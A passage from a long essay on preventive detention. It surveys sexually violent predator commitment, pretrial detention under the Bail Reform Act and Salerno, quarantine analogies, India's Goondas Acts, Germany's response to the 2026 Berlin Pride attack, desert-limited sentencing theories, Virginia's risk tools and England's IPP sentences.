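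In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court required the State to prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", but not a total lack of control. Breyer, now writing for seven justices, said that the evidence, including the diagnosis and how severe the condition was, had to distinguish the person from a "dangerous but typical recidivist". He cited an estimate that 40% to 60% of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, so without some requirement about control, a state could commit a large share of its prisoners.

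He declined to define "serious difficulty" any further. He wrote that inability to control behaviour could not be shown "with mathematical precision", and he preferred to let courts work out the details in later cases. Corrado points out that the State had made no showing that Crane lacked control at all.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, asked what the trial judge should now tell the jury. Would jurors have to find that Crane was 42% unable to control himself, or unable to do so three times out of ten? Scalia thought any wording would be either absurd or uselessly vague. He also doubted that control was the right test. A man with "a will of steel" who suffered from the delusion that every woman he met was inviting his advances would be in full control of his actions and extremely dangerous.

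Morse has criticised control tests for years, mainly in connection with criminal responsibility. In *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness*, he argues that clinicians understand and assess irresistible impulses much less well than they usually assume, and that most such cases are better described as failures of rationality. In *Against Control Tests for Criminal Responsibility* (2009), he accepts that some people find it harder than others to control their conduct, but questions whether the law needs a separate test for this difficulty.

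Replacing control with rationality as the test would change who qualifies for commitment. Scalia's deluded man would qualify because he acts on a belief that no evidence can correct, but Hendricks probably would not. He knew that he was harming children and hoped he would stop, so he could apparently see the reasons against what he did. A defender of his commitment could answer that under stress his urges kept him from thinking of those reasons. This is possible, but an expert would have to establish it, and the most direct evidence would again be Hendricks's own account.

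### From prison to commitment

Hendricks's case followed the steps in the original Kansas law. The prison had to notify the local prosecutor sixty days before releasing anyone who might qualify as a sexually violent predator, and the prosecutor then had forty-five days to decide whether to file a petition. Next, a judge decided whether there was probable cause to think the prisoner was a sexually violent predator. If so, the state moved him to a secure hospital for evaluation.

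At the trial that followed, the state paid for a lawyer and an expert if the man could not afford them, and he could cross-examine the state's witnesses. Hendricks asked for a jury. Kansas had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than *Addington* requires or than New Jersey had to meet against R.F.

If the state won, it held the man until his condition had "so changed that the person is safe to be at large". A court had to review his case every year, and Thomas read the law to require the state to prove its whole case again each time. The official in charge of the programme could authorise a petition for release at any time, and the man could also file one without permission.

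About twenty states now have such laws, and their procedures differ at almost every step. In South Carolina, the state's Office of Mental Health evaluates the prisoner before any trial, but the state can get a second opinion if it disagrees with the first. It did so with Andy Hyman, who had pleaded guilty to sexual offences against minors in 1997 and again in 2016. Reason magazine described his case in June 2026.

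The office's chief psychologist, Marie Gehle, diagnosed Hyman with pedophilic disorder but concluded that he was not especially likely to reoffend. The state then turned to Emily Gottfried, who directs a sexual behaviour clinic at the Medical University of South Carolina. Her standardised tests also put him at average risk for a sex offender. But she also used penile plethysmography, which measures small changes in the circumference of the penis while a man looks at images or listens to descriptions. Largely because of that test's result, she told the jury that his risk was heightened.

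The state's lawyer argued that the test proved a current sexual interest in children, and that this was enough "in and of itself" to commit him. The jury agreed after 22 minutes. In May 2026 the South Carolina Supreme Court unanimously ruled that such results are generally inadmissible. It cited a "glaring lack of standardization" that cast doubt on whether the results could predict reoffending. Many other courts had already excluded such results.

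The ruling removes a bad test, but the lawyer's argument was also weak because Gehle had already diagnosed the disorder, so evidence that Hyman was attracted to children mostly confirmed something she accepted. The two experts disagreed about how likely he was to act on the attraction, and even a perfect measurement of arousal would not show whether he could resist acting on it.

### Getting out

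Researchers at UCLA's Williams Institute counted more than 6,000 people held under these laws in 2020. Minnesota's record is the hardest to reconcile with the promise that they will be released once they are no longer dangerous.

Kevin Karsjens and other men in Minnesota's programme sued state officials in 2011. When the case went to trial in 2015, the programme held more than 700 people. It had not fully discharged anyone in about twenty years, although it had let a few live outside under supervision. Judge Donovan Frank ruled the programme unconstitutional, partly because the state did not regularly check whether the people it held still met the criteria for commitment. Minnesota granted its first full discharge in 2016.

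The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed Frank's ruling in January 2017, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. The appeals judges held that the law only had to be rationally related to protecting the public, and that the officials' conduct was not bad enough to "shock the conscience". They also noted that the men could petition for release.

A right to petition for release offers little protection if almost nobody succeeds. Thomas had defended the Kansas law partly because a court would review each case every year. If Minnesota did not regularly assess the people it held, nobody could know how many were still dangerous, and it released too few to learn from what they did outside.

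Conditional release lets a person live outside hospital under supervision before the state gives up control of him. In California, it has led to disputes about where people on release should live. In *Can San Diego County safely house more violent sex offenders?*, Brennan (2026) reported on two men, aged 71 and 67, whom the state had committed to hospital after long prison sentences for crimes against children. In November 2026, a San Diego judge had to decide whether to release them to state-funded homes in Boulevard, a mountain community of about 750 people.

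Seven others already lived in rural parts of the county. With these two, San Diego would have more than half of all such placements in California, so the state would have at most seventeen. Joel Anderson, a county supervisor, wanted to use group homes with round-the-clock supervision instead, as Washington State does. He argued that the homes would be more secure and give the men more freedom, since they would live where nobody was upset about having them nearby.

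Anderson may be right about the practical advantages. But if a judge agrees that a man can live safely under supervision, his lack of control no longer justifies keeping him in hospital. His future neighbours' objections, though understandable, are not evidence about his condition.

### Whether "mental abnormality" picks anyone out

Critics of SVP laws say that a "mental abnormality" may be only a new name for a man's crimes. Kansas defined it as a condition affecting a person's emotions or will that "predisposes the person to commit sexually violent offenses". An expert can infer this predisposition from a man's convictions, call it an abnormality, and then cite the abnormality as the reason he will offend again. Thomas himself wrote that Kansas could use past crimes to show either the abnormality or the danger. If the same convictions prove both, anyone with a long enough record meets the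 abnormality requirement.

Defenders of the laws can reply that doctors often infer a disorder from behaviour, as Addington's psychiatrists did from what he had said and done. A diagnosis can also draw on evidence other than crimes. Psychiatrists classify pedophilia as a serious disorder. A person can have the urges without acting on them, or abuse a child without having the disorder. Hendricks described his urges in court, so the jurors did not have to infer them from his record.

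This reply shows that some of the diagnoses refer to something real, but not that they identify people who cannot control themselves. Gehle thought Hyman had the disorder but did not think he should be committed. The critics' objection is stronger for antisocial personality disorder, because around half of male prisoners fit the diagnosis and it is little help in judging whether a particular man could have stopped himself.

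That leaves courts to rely almost entirely on the requirement of serious difficulty in control, which they have no reliable way to apply. A man who could not resist an urge and a man who did not try to may have identical records. The details of a crime sometimes help, as when Crane waited for the other customers to leave, which suggests that he could hold back when it suited him. A confession like Hendricks's also helps, but after his case a competent lawyer would tell a client not to make one. It would be perverse if the state could commit a man who admitted his problem but had to release one who kept quiet.

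The critics are therefore right about many commitments of sexually violent predators, but their objection does not refute the general view that people who cannot control themselves may be confined. Addington's delusions were evidence of a serious illness apart from any threat he made, and they help explain why he might not respond to reasons. A state that confined only people like him would be applying the principle consistently, but it would have to release many of the people it now holds as sexually violent predators, including some who will probably offend again.

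Morse calls SVP commitments "blatantly punishment by other means." He thinks that confining people only for genuine desert or disease protects liberty best, and he accepts that the public will be less safe as a result. In 2004 he also set out a positive case for confining people purely because they are dangerous, while acknowledging that it violates basic American assumptions about liberty. In 2011 he still considered openly consequentialist detention coherent, but politically and practically unacceptable.

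## The view that confinement is justified when it prevents more harm than it does

Morse rejected openly consequentialist detention, but other law professors and some philosophers defend it. They think the state may confine a sane and responsible person if doing so prevents more harm than it causes. In principle, that person could be someone who has served his sentence or never committed a crime. They regard such confinement as regulation, which involves no blame, so the state doesn't have to prove that he deserves it.

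A judge who took this view would weigh the seriousness and likelihood of the crimes a person might commit against that person's lost freedom and wages, the effect on their family and the cost of the jail. On this view, the person should get an ankle tag instead if it would prevent nearly as many crimes, and the state should release them once confinement does more harm than it prevents.

Part of this view's appeal is that it is candid about why people are confined. Paul Robinson, one of several law professors cited in Sandra Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), would prefer open preventive detention to the present practice of disguising it as punishment. Under such a system, Kansas could have held Hendricks simply because he was dangerous, without having to find that he had a mental abnormality.

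### The Bail Reform Act of 1984

American pretrial detention comes close to applying this view, although it still requires a criminal charge. Until the 1960s the official purpose of bail was to make sure defendants came back for trial, but judges who thought a defendant dangerous often set bail higher than he could pay. Reforms in that decade made this harder, crime rose, and legislators came under pressure to let judges detain dangerous defendants openly. Mayson reports that thirty-four states changed their laws between 1968 and 1984 to allow detention or restrictive conditions on grounds of danger. Congress did the same for all federal courts in the Bail Reform Act of 1984.

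Under the Act, a prosecutor who wants a defendant detained as dangerous first has to show that the charge qualifies. Crimes of violence, crimes punishable by death or life imprisonment, serious drug and terrorism crimes, and felonies that involve a gun or a child victim all qualify. Any other felony qualifies if the defendant has two earlier convictions for the more serious kinds of crime. Regardless of the charge, a judge can also hold a hearing if there is a serious risk that the defendant will flee or threaten a witness.

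The hearing normally takes place at the defendant's first court appearance. The prosecutor can usually get it delayed by up to three days and the defendant by up to five, and the defendant stays in custody meanwhile. The rules of evidence for trials do not apply, so the judge can rely on hearsay, and prosecutors often summarise what their witnesses would say instead of calling them.

The judge then considers the charge, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's history and the danger he would pose if released. The judge can detain him as dangerous only on clear and convincing evidence that no set of release conditions would reasonably assure other people's safety. The judge must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal.

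For some defendants, the judge starts by presuming that no release conditions would be enough. The presumption applies if the defendant was recently convicted of a qualifying crime that he committed while on bail, or if there is probable cause to believe that he has now committed a listed crime, such as a major drug offence or using a gun in a violent crime. He can rebut it by producing some evidence that he would be safe to release, and federal appeals courts have generally held that the government must still persuade the judge. Anyone who judges detention by its results has reason to dislike these presumptions, because they replace an estimate of what the particular defendant would do with legislators' opinion about a type of charge.

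The Act does not state how likely a future crime must be or require a risk of violence. Mayson points out that judges can detain people under it to prevent any criminal activity, and courts have treated drug dealing as a danger to the community.

### *Salerno* and the curfew for the unemployed

In 1986 federal prosecutors in New York charged Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro with racketeering and described them as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. The prosecutors asked the judge to detain both men, relying on wiretaps and on two witnesses who would say that Salerno had taken part in murder conspiracies. The judge agreed, but a federal appeals court held that the Constitution does not let the state take away all of a person's liberty "simply as a means of preventing future crimes".

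The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Salerno* by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that Congress had a legitimate regulatory goal, which was to prevent danger. He did not think detention was excessive for that goal, since the Act covered only serious charges, gave the defendant a prompt hearing, and left in place the time limits on federal trials. He also held that public safety could outweigh a defendant's liberty when the threat was serious enough. Liberty was "the norm", he wrote, and detention without trial was the "carefully limited exception".

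Rehnquist did not say how much danger was enough to justify detention. Salerno and Cafaro had challenged the Act as a whole, so the justices had to decide only whether judges could ever apply it constitutionally. Mayson thinks people have since read the decision as a much broader endorsement of detention than it was.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that calling detention "regulation" did not show that it was permissible. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much violent crime, much of it at night, and letting courts impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. Congress would not mean to punish them, so on the majority's reasoning the curfew would be regulation too. The majority could fairly reply that the curfew would be excessive because it would confine millions of harmless people. But that reply depends on some idea of how many harmless people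 are too many, and Rehnquist's opinion does not supply one.

Marshall also asked what would happen if a jury acquitted a detained defendant. The government plainly could not keep holding him as dangerous, yet the evidence about his future might be as strong as before, because the Act concerns crimes unrelated to the charge. Marshall concluded that the government was using an unproved charge to justify a detention that would be unconstitutional after an acquittal. He also noted that prosecutors had told the judge that no conditions would make Cafaro's release safe, but agreed to let him out after he began cooperating with them.

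American politicians have pushed for more detention. In August 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to identify places that had largely abolished cash bail, so that the government could withhold federal funds from them. That November, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring judges to refuse bail to people accused of murder and some other serious crimes if prosecutors show by clear and convincing evidence that bail would not reasonably protect the public. The standard of proof is lower for the risk that the defendant will not come to court. The Texas rule is closer to the harm-weighing view than Trump's order, because cash bail lets dangerous defendants go free if they can pay.

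### Whether detention is like quarantine

Supporters of preventive detention often compare it to quarantine. The state may isolate a carrier of a deadly disease to protect other people, even though he is not to blame for having it. The philosophers Derek Pereboom and Gregg Caruso argue that the state may detain a dangerous criminal on the same ground. They are not persuaded by the usual objection that a carrier does not choose to infect anyone, because they doubt that anyone has the kind of free will that could make him deserve blame or punishment.

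If confining a dangerous person is like quarantine, the state should restrict him no more than safety requires, keep him in decent conditions and try to rehabilitate him, as a hospital would try to cure a patient. Caruso adds that a government which took the comparison seriously would work on the social causes of crime, such as poverty. But the comparison does not require the person to have committed a crime, since health officials can quarantine a carrier before he infects anybody.

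Thomas Douglas, in *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), compares the two practices without denying free will. He considers offenders whom the state keeps locked up after they have served all the punishment they deserve, and rejects six possible reasons for thinking that this is always worse than quarantine in at least one respect.

He answers four of them briefly, replying that each may often be true but has exceptions. Critics say that preventive detention does less good than quarantine, that labeling people dangerous can make them more dangerous, that the label carries more stigma than quarantine does, and that detention falls mainly on disadvantaged people. But isolating someone who lives near an outbreak and has met nobody infected does little good, while detaining an unrepentant terrorist may do a lot. Quarantine can also make people more dangerous, since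 a healthy person can catch the disease there. HIV carries a heavy stigma too, and tuberculosis is especially common among homeless people and prisoners.

Douglas finds the argument from desert harder to answer. Courts are not supposed to impose more than an offender deserves, while hardly anyone asks whether a patient deserves quarantine. But the patient does not deserve it either, so the critic has to explain why desert limits courts and not health officials. The critic might say that criminal justice is partly meant to give people what they deserve. Douglas replies that people accept the limit mainly because it stops the state from punishing the innocent or punishing small wrongs harshly, and that it would be needed for this whatever punishment was for. The critic might say instead that health officials are badly placed to judge desert. Douglas answers that they hardly need to judge it,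 since they can safely assume that almost nobody in quarantine deserves to be there. He adds that they cannot leave desert to the courts, because courts do nothing to make up for an undeserved quarantine.

The other hard objection, which is close to Duff's, is that respecting a criminal means giving him reasons not to offend, while detention treats him like a dangerous animal. Douglas replies that the state often blocks harmful choices without reasoning with anyone, as when it puts a barrier down the middle of a motorway, and that it can detain someone and also offer him therapy that appeals to his reason.

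Douglas does not think that predicting a person will do wrong is in itself disrespectful. Tax officials make that kind of prediction when they watch the very rich more closely, and he sees no disrespect in it. He concedes that a prediction may be unfair if it rests on something the person can't help, such as his age or sex, but officials can also rely on his past conduct or declared plans. Detention does far more damage than a tax inspection, but Douglas doubts that this matters, because on the account he is considering, disrespect depends on the judgement behind an act and not on how much the act hurts.

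That last reply is the weakest. Detention takes away almost all of a person's decisions, while a motorway barrier stops a driver from doing one thing and a rich man under inspection can still decide to pay his taxes. Duff objects to the loss of those decisions, and his objection would stand even if the officials thought highly of the person they were detaining. Quarantine has the same effect, but usually for weeks rather than years.

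Douglas claims only that preventive detention is not always worse than quarantine, and he accepts that it may typically be worse. If the two practices are alike, detainees should probably get treatment and the mildest restrictions that work. Some writers think the state owes compensation to people in quarantine, so it might also owe compensation to people in preventive detention. American defendants who spend months in jail and are then acquitted rarely get compensation.

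### The visitor to the licence office

Mayson asks why, if danger justifies detention, the state should detain only people it has charged. She imagines a state that runs a computer check on everyone who visits its Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences. The check picks out people with at least a 16% chance of being arrested in the next six months, and the state proposes to jail them briefly. Most people would object. But 16% is also the chance of arrest for defendants whom a Florida scoring tool classed as high risk. If that risk does not justify jailing the visitors, it is hard to see why it should justify jailing the defendants.

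Mayson compares a defendant with an uncharged person who is estimated to be equally dangerous. The charge can be good evidence of dangerousness, but the estimate already takes it into account. To justify detaining only the defendant, the charge would also have to matter morally, perhaps because he forfeited some protection by offending, or because he knew that detention was one of the consequences of breaking the law. Both arguments assume that he is guilty, which nobody has proved, and fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction. Forfeiture is much easier to defend once a court has convicted him.

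Another possible difference is that the state already has the defendant in custody. If it releases him and he kills someone, its action led to the death, whereas it only failed to stop a killer it never arrested. That may explain why judges are so afraid of releasing the wrong person. But the defendant is in custody only because of the charge, and the police could not have arrested him for being a 16% risk.

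American law on searches fits Mayson's argument. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Mayson reads the Court's decisions as letting the police intrude on an arrested person without a warrant when the proceedings against him require it, as when they disarm him, but not simply to prevent unrelated crimes.

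Someone who cares only about costs and benefits might answer that defendants are cheaper to detain, because the police have already caught them. Mayson estimates that detaining ten defendants until trial would cost about $403,000, including the value of their freedom to them, and that detaining ten other people for as long would cost about $412,000, including the cost of finding and arresting them. That difference would change the decision only for people whose risk falls within a range less than one percentage point wide, and no scoring tool is that precise. Five studies published shortly before her article also found that pretrial detention makes defendants more likely to be convicted, almost entirely because more of them plead guilty, and some of those may be innocent.

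Mayson concludes that the state has no more authority to detain a defendant than to detain anyone else who is equally dangerous. A state could comply with this principle by detaining fewer defendants. She proposes that judges restrain a defendant for dangerousness only if there is a substantial risk that he will commit a serious violent crime within about six months and no milder measure would reduce the risk enough. Scoring tools would then have to predict arrests for violence, whereas many now predict arrests of any kind, which can include an arrest for an unpaid traffic fine.

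A state could also comply by detaining more people who face no charge. Mayson thinks this is unlikely. The best predictors of violence are past arrests and convictions for violence, so few people without a recent serious charge would reach a high threshold. She also suggests that a standard that applies to everyone is harder to abuse, because voters cannot assume it will affect only other people. But she admits that a society willing to detain people at low risk could use her principle to detain many more of them, since the principle requires the same threshold for everyone but does not set how high it should be.

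Anyone who holds the harm-weighing view consistently has to accept some detention without charge. If preventing harm is what justifies confinement, then confining someone who is very likely to kill can be justified even if the police have never arrested him.

### Detention without charge in India

India's constitution expressly allows preventive detention. Detainees do not have an arrested person's usual rights to consult a lawyer and to appear before a magistrate within a day. To hold someone for more than three months, the government generally needs the approval of an advisory board. The National Security Act of 1980 allows detention for up to a year. Several states have their own laws for people they regard as habitual troublemakers, popularly called Goondas Acts after a word for thugs.

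*The Goondas Act* (2026), a July article in the Indian magazine The Week, describes governments of different parties relying heavily on preventive detention laws, even though India's Supreme Court has called preventive detention "repugnant to democratic ideas and an anathema to the rule of law". Judges have also repeatedly said that it should not replace ordinary prosecution. Supporters say that governments need the laws to fight organised crime and keep public order. Experts told the magazine that the laws would not disappear soon. They criticised the way officials use them and called for stronger procedural safeguards.

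Better procedure would help, but officials would still be tempted to detain a suspect as a future danger instead of prosecuting him, because they would not have to prove that he committed a crime. If he then does nothing wrong, they can say that the detention worked. Defenders of harm-weighing should object to this as strongly as anyone, because nobody is checking whether the detention prevents any harm. India's experience also counts against Mayson's hope that voters will be careful with a power that could be used on them, since a voter who hears about a law against thugs is likely to assume that it is meant for somebody else.

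### The Berlin attack of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Abdul Ballout, a 21-year-old Islamist, drove into a crowd in a Berlin park on the night of the city's Pride celebrations. He killed one woman and injured 31 others, and the police shot him dead the next day. DW's *Berlin Pride attack* (2026) reports that the German authorities already knew he had set out to join the Islamic State group in Syria in 2025, and that the authorities in Lebanon had arrested him on the way and later deported him. In May 2026 a Berlin court convicted him of preparing a serious act of violence, gave him a suspended sentence of 22 months and released him.

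Germany's Joint Counter-Terrorism Center, through which its security agencies share information, had classified Ballout as dangerous, but the court never received that assessment. According to German press investigations described by Ellerton (2026) in *Ankle Monitoring, Detention, and Criminal Law*, a federal police scoring tool had also rated him high-risk. The police watched him occasionally after his release but stopped when they concluded that he was behaving unobtrusively.

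The court had looked mainly at what he had already done. According to PBS's *Suspect in deadly Berlin Pride attack is killed in confrontation with police*, it considered that he had confessed, that he seemed to have distanced himself from Islamic State, and that no actual threat had materialised. Prosecutors had sought two years and ten months in prison, and had appealed.

After the attack the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, called for wider preventive detention of *Gefährder*, people whom the police expect to commit serious political crimes. Ellerton explains that the power already exists but varies between states. Bavaria allows detention for up to two months with a court order, and other states allow less. By 3 August Berlin had ordered ankle tags for four *Gefährder* and had held one person over a weekend, as ntv reported in *Vier Gefährder in Berlin werden mit Fußfesseln überwacht*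 (2026). In September the federal cabinet adopted a ten-point plan that includes more use of ankle tags and preventive detention. AK Polis' *Nach dem Anschlag auf den Berliner CSD* (2026) reproduces the plan.

In hindsight, detaining Ballout until after the attack would clearly have prevented more harm than it caused. But short detention works only if the police know roughly when someone will strike, and even the Bavarian maximum of two months might not have been long enough. DW's *Germany reviews Berlin Pride attack security failures* (2026) reports that the attack came ten weeks after his sentencing, so two months in custody from that day would have ended more than a week too early.

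Longer detention would mean holding more people who would have done no harm. According to DW's *Germany* (2026), Germany had about 420 people classified as Islamist threats at the time and perhaps 9,000 Islamists the authorities considered potentially violent. The criminologist Jörg Kinzig, whom Ellerton quotes, points out that most people assessed as dangerous do not commit serious crimes.

Weighing the harms also means considering what else could have stopped Ballout. He had already committed a crime for which the court could have kept him in prison, and DW suggests that it might have done so if it had seen the assessment. The cabinet also plans to improve the exchange of information between the security agencies and the courts, which might have prevented this attack without detaining anyone who had not been convicted.

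## The view that a past crime permits longer confinement for future risk

Abdul Ballout already had a conviction when he attacked the crowd in Berlin, and many people think this would have made it easier to justify detaining him. In their view, someone who commits a serious crime loses part of his protection against preventive detention.

Supporters of this view disagree about how much longer the state may hold an offender because of his future risk. Suppose two men, Price and Doyle, commit identical robberies, and any prison sentence from three to six years would be deserved. Price is unlikely to commit another violent crime, and Doyle is likely to.

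### A range set by desert

The law professor Norval Morris argued in *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974) that what an offender deserves is too imprecise to determine one correct sentence. It rules out sentences that are plainly too harsh or too lenient and leaves a range in between. Within that range a judge can pursue practical aims, such as preventing crime, but should impose no more punishment than those aims require. This theory is called limiting retributivism.

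Morris at first distrusted predictions of dangerousness. By 1985, when he and Marc Miller published *Predictions of Dangerousness*, he was willing to let them influence a sentence on two conditions. The sentence must never exceed what the offender would deserve without the prediction. The state must also have reliable evidence that he is substantially more likely to offend than other people with a similar record who committed a similar crime. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that Doyle is substantially more likely to offend than other robbers with similar records, not just that robbers often reoffend.

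Price would get about three years and Doyle up to six. The judge would fix both terms at sentencing, and Doyle would go home after six years even if every prison officer expected him to rob someone else.

Doyle could complain that he is serving twice as long as Price for the same crime. Morris could answer that six years was never unjust and that Price was lucky to get less. This is a good answer if desert is that imprecise, but its strength depends heavily on how wide the range is. If legislators decided that a robber could deserve anything from three to thirty years, Morris could defend a tenfold difference in the same way. *Preventive Justice* (Slobogin, 2021) describes the sentencing guidelines Minnesota adopted in 1980 as consistent with Morris's view. Their ranges span about 20 months for less serious felonies and about 120 months for the most serious ones, which leaves a lot of room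 for prediction.

### Release when the risk falls

Slobogin would rely on prediction much more. In *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011), he proposed that legislators set wide sentencing ranges, tied only loosely to desert, and that experts in reducing reoffending decide later when each prisoner can leave. He calls this preventive justice. Ashworth and Zedner use the phrase more critically, for state prevention in general.

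His 2021 version has stricter rules on release. An expert parole board would have to free every prisoner at the low end of his range unless a statistical scoring tool showed a high risk of violent crime. Price would go home after three years. Doyle would stay if the tool still rated him high-risk, but he could leave in the fourth year if he completed a treatment programme and his score fell. Morris's judge would have had to guess at the trial how dangerous Doyle would be years later.

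Slobogin also requires the state to have evidence of a crime, or of conduct that is about to lead to one, before it detains anybody. He applies this even to a psychopath who belongs to a gang that fights over territory and whose future violence might be nearly certain. If the state could detain people for their age, poverty or mental disorder, he argues, they would have no realistic way to avoid detention. Under his rules, longer or harsher confinement requires a greater risk, and the state has to use the least drastic measure that works, which may not be prison. The government has to prove the risk with actuarial estimates or, if none exist, with the person's past antisocial conduct. The prisoner may answer with a clinician's opinion, even though it may be less reliable.

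Slobogin expects this system to leave far fewer people in prison. He cites a study of three states which estimated that about half the prisoners could be released if danger were the only reason to hold them. PATTERN, a federal scoring tool, initially classed 48% of the prisoners in its sample as low or minimum risk.

Slobogin, however, wants fewer and broader ranges than Minnesota's. If legislators set the range for robbery at two to ten years, Doyle could serve ten, and the promise that he will get no more than he deserves would mean much less. Parole boards are also reluctant to release people. The law professor Kevin Reitz, whom Slobogin quotes, found that American boards became steadily more afraid of public criticism as prison numbers rose. Slobogin would make the tool's result binding in most cases, so that a board member who frees a low-risk prisoner can say he had no choice. That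 might work, as long as legislators don't lower the cut-off for "high risk" after someone the tool rated low-risk commits a murder.

### Losing protection

Morris and Slobogin both use desert to limit how long someone can be imprisoned for the risk he poses. Other writers think that an offender can lose some of his right not to be detained preventively, so that his detention need not count as punishment.

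Alec Walen sets out one such theory in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011). He thinks the state normally owes responsible adults a presumption that they will obey the law, which protects them from long-term preventive detention. A person convicted of a sufficiently serious crime, or of enough crimes, can lose this presumption temporarily or even permanently. For Walen, the loss is part of the punishment, but the detention that may follow is preventive, so the state can impose it only if the person is dangerous and shouldn't treat them as though they were still being punished.

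Doyle might deserve four years in prison for the robbery and lose his status for another five. If he were still dangerous after four years, the state could hold him for up to five more, in better conditions than prison. Price would lose the same status but go home, because the state would have no reason to detain him. If one robbery were not serious enough for a person to lose his status, Doyle would go home too.

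Kimberly Ferzan starts from self-defence in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011). A woman may use force against a man who is culpably attacking her because his attack makes him liable to it. Ferzan argues that someone who culpably sets out to harm others can likewise make himself liable to restraint by the state, even before his conduct amounts to an attempt. This liability depends on the threat he is creating now, so Doyle's old robbery would not be enough to hold him once he had served his sentence, but the state could restrain him if he began collecting weapons for another robbery.

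| | Price, low risk | Doyle, high risk | What could keep Doyle confined after year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | About three years | Up to six years | Nothing |
| Slobogin | Three years | Three to six years, depending on reviews | A wider range for robbery |
| Walen | The deserved sentence | The deserved sentence, then possible detention | His lost status, if he is still dangerous |
| Ferzan | The deserved sentence | The deserved sentence | Culpable steps towards a new crime |

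Ferzan's theory is easier to defend than Walen's because it does not hold a past crime against a man for years. But it gives the state little help with Doyle, who may have no plan when he leaves prison and form one a month later. Walen's theory covers Doyle, but Walen has to explain why a robbery should deprive him of protection for five years rather than one or fifty. If the loss should be proportionate to the crime, then the crime again limits the total time Doyle can be locked up, and the theory starts to look like Morris's with a higher limit. Walen can reply that preventive detention is different from prison and should not count towards the same total. Whether that is true depends on how the state runs preventive detention, and Germany got into trouble over how it ran its own.

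### How Virginia puts a score into a sentence

In Virginia, risk can affect a sentence through the state's sentencing guidelines. A prosecutor or probation officer fills in worksheets that award points for the crime and the defendant's record, and the total produces a recommended sentence. The guidelines are advisory, but a judge who departs from them must give written reasons.

In 1994 the state's legislators asked its sentencing commission to find out whether a risk tool could identify a quarter of the drug and property offenders bound for prison or jail as safe to punish in some other way. The tool went into use statewide in 2002. If the guidelines recommend confinement for a drug, larceny or fraud offender with no violent record, the official fills in another sheet that assigns points for factors such as age, sex and previous convictions. A low total leads to a recommendation for an alternative,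 such as probation or treatment. According to Slobogin, the tool classed 63% of the drug offenders and 43% of the larceny and fraud offenders as low-risk, which meant a 10% to 15% chance of reoffending within three years. The recommendation is not binding, and judges often ignore it.

In 2001, Virginia adopted a tool for sex offenders that worked in the opposite direction. A high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on the number of points, but left the bottom unchanged. At the highest level, a recommended maximum of ten years became forty.

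Morris could accept the tool for drug and property offenders, as long as the milder sentences are not too lenient for the crimes. He probably could not accept the one for sex offenders. If a man deserved at most ten years, his risk score cannot make him deserve forty. A defender could say that Virginia's ranges are based largely on past sentences, so the old maximum never measured what offenders deserved, and forty years may have been deserved before the score was considered. But if the same crime can deserve either ten years or forty, desert hardly limits the sentence. Neither tool would apply to Price or Doyle, because robbery is a violent crime but not a sexual one.

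The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score, within limits, in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

### Imprisonment for public protection

England and Wales went much further than Virginia. In July 2000 Roy Whiting murdered eight-year-old Sarah Payne. He had been released early from a four-year sentence for abducting and assaulting another girl. *Sentences of "imprisonment for public protection" (IPPs) have been widely condemned*, from the British magazine The Week, describes the outcry as one reason the Labour government created a new sentence for dangerous offenders who did not qualify for life imprisonment.

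Judges began imposing imprisonment for public protection (IPP) in April 2005. It applied to 96 violent and sexual offences with maximum sentences of ten years or more. A judge had to impose IPP on an adult who committed one of these offences if a life sentence was not appropriate and the judge found a "significant risk" that the offender would cause serious harm by committing further offences on a longer statutory list. If the offender already had a conviction for an offence on that list, the judge had to assume that he posed such a risk unless this would be unreasonable.

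The judge then set a minimum term, called a tariff, to reflect the seriousness of the crime. If four years was the right fixed sentence for Doyle, his tariff would be about two, because prisoners with fixed sentences were normally released halfway through. After two years he could apply to the Parole Board. But the board could release him only if it was satisfied that confining him was no longer necessary to protect the public, so any doubt counted against him. Slobogin would have doubt count in favor of release.

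A prisoner could complete rehabilitation courses to show that his risk had fallen, but there were too few places. In *James, Wells and Lee v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had detained three men arbitrarily after their short tariffs ended, during periods when they had no reasonable access to the courses they needed.

In 2008 Parliament removed the presumption, let judges choose whether to impose IPP, and in most cases required a tariff of at least two years. It abolished the sentence in 2012 but did not release the people already serving it. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The Pains of Indeterminacy, and the Pains of Hope* quotes the government of the day's admission that IPP sentences were "unclear, inconsistent and have been used far more than was ever intended". Courts had imposed 8,711 of them by the time of abolition, counting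 a parallel sentence for children, according to the Howard League's *Terminating your IPP licence* (2026).

The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) shows that the number of IPP prisoners who had never been released fell from 6,078 in June 2012 to 832 on 30 September 2026. The Ministry's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) shows that about eight in ten of those still inside at the end of June 2026 who had passed their tariff, or minimum term, had been held for at least ten years beyond it. Some of the original crimes were not especially grave. The prisons writer Russell Webster reported from a parliamentary inquiry that, in 2022, 188 people with tariffs of less than two years were at least ten years past them, and so had served more than six times their tariffs.

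A released IPP prisoner is still serving his sentence under licence conditions, and the probation service can send him back to prison without a new conviction. A minister explained in the Ministry of Justice's *Prisoners* (2026) that the service does this when it judges that his risk has become unmanageable and that he is behaving as he did around the time of the original offence. At the end of June 2026, 1,415 people were back in prison on this basis, many more than had never been released.

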